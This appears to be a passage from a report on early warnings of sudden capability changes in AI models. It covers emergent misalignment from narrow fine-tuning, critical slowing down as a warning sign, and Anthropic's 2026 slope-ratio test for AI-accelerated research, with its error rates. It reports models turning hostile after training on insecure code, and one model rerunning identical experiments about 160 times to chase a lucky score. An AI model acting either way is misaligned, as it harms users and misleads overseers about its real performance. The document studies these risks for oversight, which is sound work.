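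In the finished model, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16. The results during training are more discouraging for early warning. The researchers calculated a simplified version of λ for all 154 saved copies of the model. This version in effect counts the directions in which the data constrain a component. Outside the bracket circuit, changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in a component's importance. For the 26 components in the circuit, which produced the ability, the correlation was only 0.09. Their importance had grown mainly because they made stronger use of directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

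A simpler measure, the average curvature of the loss, did better, with a correlation of 0.51 across all components. But most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A developer tracking this measure would see that the model was changing but could tell little about what it was learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Unlike the abilities discussed so far, emergent misalignment is harmful, and it can arise from seemingly limited training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families,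 and that a very small add-on to a model's weights can cause it.

These models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the change. A better order parameter is the rate at which a grader marks answers to open-ended questions as misaligned. But this rate measures the misbehaviour itself, so it gives advance warning only if it begins to rise while the problem is still minor.

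According to Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the gradient norm, the size of the correction computed from each batch of data, peaked before the model's behaviour changed. A developer can record this number with almost no extra computation and without knowing what to look for. However, the gradient norm also jumps for ordinary reasons, such as an unusual batch of data, so using it alone would produce many false alarms. It would be more useful as a signal to run the behavioural test.

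A warning might even be possible before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions before any narrow training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This method requires a known set of questions and a known kind of bad training data. Both are realistic for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, so the company could screen the riskiest cases in advance.

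### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have a warning sign that doesn't require knowing how a system works inside. As a lake gets closer to turning from clear to murky, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances such as storms. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues made this effect, called critical slowing down, widely known as a possible warning of sudden change in many kinds of system.

The quantities to measure are a system's variance and the correlation between one measurement and the next, as a simple model shows. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each step, and each step adds new random noise with a variance of 1. The system's variance is then 1/(1 − a²), and the correlation is a.

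| Disturbance remaining after one step | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 69 | 50 |

As the system gets closer to the tipping point, it recovers more slowly, fluctuates more widely, and each measurement looks more like the last.

The record in other fields is mixed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes a study that recorded a person's emotions ten times a day for 239 days and found the warning signs before a shift into depression. But it cautions that in noisy biological systems, critical slowing down doesn't always mean that a transition is coming. Some transitions come without it, as *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports. The signs can even be reversed. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes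 systems whose stable state gets narrower and steeper before a change, which makes variance and correlation fall.

There is little evidence from neural networks. Truong cites work by Hennick and Corlouer on critical slowing down during training. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) followed a language model as it learned to solve individual problems by reinforcement learning. The length of its solutions varied most just as accuracy jumped, which is too late for a warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that a small model made more errors during a transition than in the 100 passes through the data before it, and proposed using similar statistics as an early warning for larger jumps. None of this work establishes how far ahead a warning would come or how often it would be false.

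Training also makes the usual signs hard to interpret. Dong measured a 2.5-fold difference in the strength of training noise between networks that had acquired a skill and networks that had not yet acquired it. In the simple model, a 2.5-fold increase in noise strength would raise the variance as much as an increase in a from 50% to 84%, even though recovery would be no slower. To avoid this confusion, a developer could measure recovery directly by saving a copy of the network, disturbing its parameters slightly, and timing how long further training takes to repair the damage. Repeating this often on a very large model would take a lot of computation.

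### Warnings for the next model

Most of these signals could help a developer during a training run, but policies usually call for a forecast of whether the next model, which may be several times larger, will need stronger safeguards. Dong and Howe both came closer to this by applying a rule learned from some networks to others. But each forecast needed a measurement from inside the new network after its training had begun, so neither method could help a developer decide whether to start training.

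Smaller models may not show the problem. In Dong's experiments, a model with 70 million parameters never learned to pick up labels from examples in the prompt in 143,000 steps, while one with 160 million learned it at around step 12,400. Something similar can happen with misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code using add-ons of different sizes. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the smallest add-on caused the most misalignment. With it, 15.8% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 3.1% with the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model didn't show this pattern, so a developer who had studied only that model would not have known that small add-ons were the greater risk.

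Nobody has yet shown that an internal signal in one generation of models can predict a dangerous ability in the next. To test this, researchers could record the signals in the smaller models of a public family such as Pythia, publish forecasts for the larger ones, and count the misses and false alarms.

In the meantime, internal signals could help developers decide when to test. Those that sign the European code could add a sudden change in λ or the gradient norm to their trigger points, and a false alarm would only require one extra round of tests.

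## What happened when Anthropic tested for a break in its capability trend?

The closest thing to a real trial of an emergence test as a safety trigger took place at Anthropic in 2026. The company's policy has a threshold that is met if AI progress doubles in speed because AI is doing the research. In April, Anthropic looked for a trend break, a lasting change in the rate at which its models improve, and found that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the old trend. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the change and that the company had not met the threshold. On November 10, after several more estimates and an outside investigation, it announced that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. Outsiders can't determine what caused the change because Anthropic has withheld most of the relevant evidence.

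### What counts as acceleration

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is its models' ability to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions.

- Speed: Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
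- Cause: it must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or compute, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

That wording is from version 3.4. Version 3.1, in force in April, set the same threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests, summarised the threshold as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automated research.

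Doubled progress means two ordinary years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year, because compute triples and methods become three times as efficient. Doubled progress would therefore multiply effective compute by roughly 81 in a single year. Doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers would fall well short of that, because compute also limits progress and each new idea is harder to find than the last.

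Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop. A company could meet the speed condition by hiring or by buying more chips, so the cause condition is necessary. The cause only has to be plausible, but the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be of the doubling, an omission that became important in August.

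### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

To measure the speed of progress, Anthropic needed a scale that covers old and new models alike. No single benchmark will do, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. In its standard form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark like this:

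score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts every C, D and a until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible, and each model's C is its index score.

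Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. Models with abilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each model's ability is ten points higher than the last, but the top two scores differ by only three percentage points, which makes those models hard to distinguish. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its AECI had wide error bars. Anthropic estimated the error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

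The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, but only a few models and benchmarks connect the public data to the internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score.

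### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots AECI against release date, using each model's best-scoring configuration and dropping any model that doesn't beat all earlier ones. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic did this for three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview.

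With so few models, the choice of breakpoint has a large effect on the ratio. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, scores rise by a steady 16 points a year, and then one model scores 8 points above that trend. If the later line starts at the model just before that one, it rises at 48 points a year, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3. With the same scores, the best-fitting later line gives a ratio of 1.8 if it starts one model earlier and 1.4 if it starts two models earlier.

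Dropping the models that fail to set a record also makes the test slow to register that a jump has ended, though it is good at registering the jump itself. After that 8-point jump, new models that went straight back to the old line would take six months to set another record, and the test would ignore them until then.

The ratio also depends on the scale. Multiplying every AECI score by ten would leave it unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale would raise it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of outside analyses of the AECI data, finds that a steady rise in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. The same progress would therefore look steady when plotted as AECI and exponential when plotted as task length. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics applies to trend breaks too, although the policy does settle on a logarithmic scale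 by counting 81-fold growth as double ninefold growth.

### A test of sudden change over time

Anthropic doesn't call this a test for emergence, but it has most of the parts of one. The early line serves as the forecast, and the slope ratio measures how far later models exceeded it. Together they cover the "could not be predicted by extrapolation" half of the machine-learning definition, and Anthropic specifies the method of extrapolation.

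Anthropic's test does not check the other half, that an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones. It plots the AECI, an average over hundreds of benchmarks, against time rather than model size. An ability could suddenly appear on one benchmark and hardly change the AECI. The trend can also break without any ability emerging with scale. If a company suddenly doubled the rate at which it bought computing power, its models might follow a scaling law exactly and still break the trend over time. Safety staff would then have less time before each new level of ability.

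Time is arguably the better axis for a tripwire, since safeguards take time to build. The acceleration threshold also has a stated route to harm, which emergence in general lacks. A feedback loop would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. But the threshold also requires Anthropic to determine what caused a jump in a score, and a chart of the scores can't show whether it was AI or people.

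### April: a bend, and four reasons to discount it

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio because its automated research tasks could no longer rule out the threshold. They could do so when a model failed them, but Mythos Preview, like the models immediately before it, exceeded the top human levels on them. The company also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had found that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. A trend test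 can at least detect such a speedup.

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model Anthropic used as the breakpoint, so that choice determined whether the measured pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic reran the fit without certain groups of benchmarks and models and described the ratio as relatively stable, but also acknowledged in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the speed of progress.

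1. Interviews with the people involved confirmed that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflected the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on later models was still unknown.
3. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
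4. Employees had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. When Anthropic followed these up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

The interviews are the best of the four pieces of evidence, but they are also the hardest for Anthropic to share publicly because the advances are secret. Outside reviewers received more detail.

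If the ratio always reflects help from older models, as the second reason implies, it can never show whether the model under test is speeding up progress. By the time a developer sees the scores bend, it will have spent months using the models that caused the change. The policy lets Anthropic act earlier, on progress that it expects, but in April the company wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

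None of the four was decisive. According to the system card, the main factor was the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures the card describes, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

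The bend triggered no safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking skills, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The company also had not fixed a ratio or a set of breakpoints before it saw the result, since it introduced the test with the same model that bent the line. The test therefore did not meet the standard for a tripwire set out at the start.

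### April to September: back below two

The new slope did not hold for every model. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, scored close to the old trend, and dprkay was struck by how much better Mythos Preview scored. Opus 4.7 did not count toward the slope ratio, however, because it set no record.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering its models up to mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but had not yet doubled its speed. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, notes that Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. The report also disclosed an internal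 model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that this model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly.

The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was an acceleration of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

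METR was right about that. A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so treating 1.97 as safely below the threshold makes sense only if the burden of proof is on those who think Anthropic has crossed it. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, the policy placed that burden on the company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. If so, the warning was about four months late.

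The estimated speed-up stayed below two times in later system cards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from the card for a model in the smaller Haiku line.

### November: METR's estimate and Anthropic's announcement

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

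| Measurement | Rate of progress compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The earlier trend ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Dprkay gives the slope of METR's recent line as about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope must have been about 15. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

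METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. If AI accounted for exactly 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Under the policy, AI need only be a substantial cause of the doubling.

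Whether the result was a surprise depended on the forecaster. Mowshowitz considered it obvious, but he reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Anthropic had adopted Greenblatt's range as an official forecast and promised to act on any result above it, METR's central estimate would easily have triggered that action.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence. The same week, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the prospectus on November 10. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic now wrote that it had met the threshold,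 based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Yet in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerds a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The statements also show that meeting the threshold now depended on the word "expect". In April, Anthropic had cited the threshold's forward-looking wording as a reason to discount a bend in past scores. By November, it was relying on that wording to declare the threshold met. Relying on expectations is sensible when the measurement lags, because a developer that waited for proof would get it only after the faster models existed. But no outsider could have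 predicted the date of the announcement from the AECI, which was as compatible with a declaration in August as with one in November.

### What the announcement obliges Anthropic to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. For this level, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
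- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security problems, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles;
- carry out systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, partly by examining the model's internals;
- make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme;
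- publish the status of all this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

The table of thresholds gives no deadlines for these. In the table, Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that even top-tier states would gain little ability to cause catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

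Anthropic's firmest duty is to get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model. It must send the reviewer a version redacted only for legal reasons, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. It is unclear whether the duty applies in that case. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly in the lead is broader, since it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic is about to develop.

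These consequences are light for a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress, and the threshold was hard to measure. The policy half acknowledges this by suggesting that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

### Three explanations for the bend

METR and Cotra think that AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra asks how much more productive researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, doubling would mean an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a 9-fold one. If compute keeps tripling each year, the remaining 27-fold gain must come from methods. That is three ordinary years' worth, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

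Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra combines labour and experiments in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs, each raised to a power. METR (2026) used the same formula in July to estimate how much extra code speeds up research. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so each has a power of one half, and tripling the speed of progress in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

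This is well below what Anthropic calculated in April, when it thought that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it then observed. In Cotra's formula, with gains split evenly between compute and methods, that corresponds to giving labour an exponent of about 0.3 instead of 0.5. An uplift of 12 times speeds up overall progress about 2.2-fold with an exponent of 0.5 but only about 1.6-fold with 0.3, so whether progress doubled depends on the exponent. Nobody has measured the exponent well, and the reports of uplift are rough, so the calculation shows only that AI could have doubled the speed of progress.

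The blogger nostalgebraist has defended a different explanation, that Anthropic benefited later than its competitors from reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's trend would then look slow at first and fast afterwards, even if its researchers worked at the same pace throughout. METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers would fit, because the trend for the whole industry would bend less than the trend for a company that was catching up. METR offers two other readings of that figure, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

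Epoch AI allows for this possibility in its analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated. One of its seven candidate statistical models fits separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning AI models, with different levels and slopes. Others curve gradually upward, and one uses a statistical criterion to choose between a single line and a line with one break. Anthropic always fits two lines to calculate its slope ratio, so the ratio can show how sharp a bend is but not whether a gradual curve or a change in the type of AI model describes the data better.

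The remaining explanation is a one-off step. Mythos Preview may have belonged to a larger class of model than the Opus line, in which case the AECI would rise once and then continue at its old rate. The growth of a total can similarly speed up when its composition changes, even if none of its parts grows faster. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies was growing faster partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, had become a larger share of it.

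A single jump with no change in slope no longer fits the data well. Mowshowitz accepts that it was a valid reading of the public models alone, but METR's chart also includes unreleased internal models, which continue upward at the faster rate. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and let the slope change afterward, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one. It rose to 1.69 times when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the model. Dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about double only recently.

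METR's finding on compute is also evidence against a jump in capability that came only from a bigger training run. But dprkay reasons that if Mythos Preview was on trend for training compute, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have been substantially below trend. That would be puzzling, because Anthropic would have had to use less compute for them just as its methods were improving.

### Evidence that would separate them

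The three explanations predict different results, at least roughly.

| Evidence | AI is speeding up research | Reasoning gains arrived late | Mythos was a one-off step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next models | Progress stays fast or gets faster | Progress slows as the gains run out | Progress continues at the old rate from a higher level |
| Scores without step-by-step reasoning | Bend as well | Bend much less | Step up as well |
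| Successive models of similar size | Improve faster | Improve faster for a time | Improve at the old rate |
| Other developers | Bend if AI does as much of their research | Bend when they adopted the training | Bend only if they also moved to larger models |

Anthropic could check the second row now. It treats the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two separate models in the AECI, so it already has both sets of scores and could calculate a slope ratio for each. A bend in the scores without reasoning would count against the late-arrival explanation but wouldn't refute it, because reasoning training may also improve the answers a model gives immediately.

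The public evidence on the third row is ambiguous. A line that dprkay fitted to recent models outside the Mythos family rises 34.8 points a year, more than twice the old slope, which seems to be evidence against a one-off step. However, Anthropic may have trained these models partly on Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up quickly even if research hadn't sped up. Dprkay considers this only a partial explanation. The line can't stay that steep for long, because it would soon overtake the Mythos family.

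More data on scores would still leave the cause uncertain, and the redactions matter most for that question. METR, which had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

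The missing evidence might not settle whether AI caused the bend, even if Anthropic published it. METR described much of it as open to several plausible interpretations, and wrote that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher whom METR quoted preferred an explanation other than AI, but the report blacks it out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researcher agrees with nostalgebraist, favours the one-off step, or has some other explanation in mind.

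Evidence from public models only partly makes up for this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from such models on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

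## How often would such a test err, and how late would it be?

A developer that finishes only a few models a year can't test both quickly and reliably for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. If it finishes one a quarter, it needs six to nine months to tell a doubling from no change, with an 11% chance of a false alarm and an 11% chance of missing a real doubling. If the speed has doubled, the developer will by then have made at least a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Real tests are less reliable, because benchmarks run out of hard tasks, equal score gains can reflect unequal gains in ability, and the developer usually chooses which benchmarks and models to count.

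### An illustration with one model a quarter

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company's capability index has been rising by 13.6 points a year, close to the earlier pace of Anthropic's index, and the company knows this rate exactly. It finishes one model a quarter. Each score differs from the model's true ability by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 2 points of the true value. Then progress doubles to 27.2 points a year.

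To estimate the new rate, the company fits a straight line to the models it has finished since the change. Noise causes an error in the line's slope, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. It equals the noise divided by the square root of the summed squared distances between the release dates and their average. Two models released three months apart are each an eighth of a year from their average date, so the standard error is 2/√(2 × 0.125²), or about 11.3 points a year. It falls to 5.7 with three models and 2.5 with five, mainly because the releases span more time. The change the company is looking for, 13.6 points a year, is therefore 1.2 standard errors with two models, 2.4 with three and 5.4 with five.

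Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. A test that triggers only when the estimated slope ratio reaches 2 will miss an exact doubling half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. Waiting for more models doesn't change this. A lower cut-off catches more doublings but also causes more false alarms, in which the test triggers although the rate hasn't changed at all.

| Models since the change | Act at a ratio of 2 | Act at a ratio of 1.5 | Act unless a doubling can be ruled out |
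|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% missed, 11% false alarms | 27% missed, 27% false alarms | 5% missed, 67% false alarms |
| 3 | 50% missed, 0.8% false alarms | 11% missed, 11% false alarms | 5% missed, 22% false alarms |
| 4 | 50% missed, under 0.01% false alarms | 3% missed, 3% false alarms | 5% missed, 2% false alarms |
| 5 | 50% missed, almost no false alarms | 0.4% missed, 0.4% false alarms | 5% missed, almost no false alarms |

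The last column shows a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company, as Anthropic's policy did until February 2026. The company acts unless its estimate is so low that a true doubling would produce an estimate that low less than 5% of the time. With two models, this rule makes the company act most of the time whether or not anything has changed, but with four it works about as well as the 1.5 cut-off.

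The best rule depends on how much damage a miss does compared with a false alarm. Suppose the company has three models, and there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled and a four-in-five chance that it hasn't changed. If a miss does as much damage as a false alarm, a cut-off of 2 is slightly better than 1.5. If a miss does ten times as much, the expected damage with a cut-off of 2 is more than three times as high as with either alternative.

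The test would err more often in practice than the table shows, for several reasons. A real speed-up of 1.5 times would set off the 1.5 rule half the time, although the policy is meant to catch only a doubling. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. If nothing had changed, a company that applied the 1.5 cut-off to its latest three models every quarter would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in four tests. The baseline also has to be estimated. If the company estimated it from eight earlier models with the same spacing and noise, the error rates with five new models would rise from 0.4% to about 1.5%. If the baseline were known exactly but the noise doubled, they would rise from 0.4% to about 9%.

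### What happens during the wait

Releasing three models takes six months if the first arrives just as progress speeds up, and almost nine if progress speeds up right after a release. At the doubled rate, the company makes 12 to 18 months of ordinary progress in that time. If the safeguards then take six months to build, it makes another year of ordinary progress before they are ready. The test therefore gives enough lead time only if the danger is at least two to two and a half years of ordinary progress away when the acceleration begins.

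A company could get a faster warning by measuring how far its newest model is above the old line, instead of waiting for a new slope. In the illustration, a model released three months after the doubling is on average 3.4 points above the line, and the next one is 6.8 points above it. An alarm set at 4 points would go off falsely for about 2% of models, and the second model after a doubling would set it off 92% of the time, which is far more reliable than the slope test with two models.

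However, this alarm can't distinguish a lasting change from a single good model. That matters for Anthropic's threshold, which is about a feedback loop, but much less for a dangerous ability, because one good model may be enough to cause harm.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was in hacking

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* measured a distance of this kind for hacking. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared recent models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

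Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. After some companies had begun using Mythos Preview to search their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to this search programme, so heavier searching might explain much of the increase. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives.

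The exploit result is good evidence of a jump, since even the low end of the interval is three months ahead. However, Epoch AI chose a model that people were already arguing about, and published two months after Anthropic announced it. A tripwire would need its benchmarks and cut-off set before the model existed. It would also have to specify which version of a model counts, because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

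### Simulations of an acceleration

The best evidence on error rates comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly sped up, then tried to detect the change from the scores alone. Their program chose the breakpoint itself and raised an alarm if the slope ratio passed a cut-off. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Detection took about four times as long with eight times the noise, and was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

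These times are much shorter than in the illustration, partly because the simulations had 40 to 120 models a year. With 60 models a year instead of four, the illustration's company would reach the precision of its three-model test in a little over three months instead of six. A single developer releases far fewer models than that, so the quick detection applies better to an industry-wide index than to one company's.

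The program also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the test caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive gradually.

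On real data, the program detected a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This was just under the cut-off of 2, so the test would not have triggered. The acceleration was probably real, because METR's separate measurements of how long a task AI can complete suggested a speed-up of about 1.75 times in the same year. Anthropic's estimates in 2026 also fell just short of 2, at 1.97 and 1.9.

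An estimate can be useful even when it crosses no threshold, and a yes-or-no test would discard that information. METR's judgement that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, and all of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

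### A break, a curve or a new kind of model

A slope ratio describes progress as two straight lines, but progress may have followed a curve. Suppose an index's growth rate rises steadily from 10 to 30 points a year over four years, with no break. The second half's slope is 1.67 times the first half's, but the last year's slope is 2.2 times the first year's, and a developer could honestly report either ratio.

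In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well straight, broken and curved trends predict four measures of ability. It fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date, checked how well the trend predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a better test than checking which trend fits past data most closely, because a flexible curve can fit random noise.

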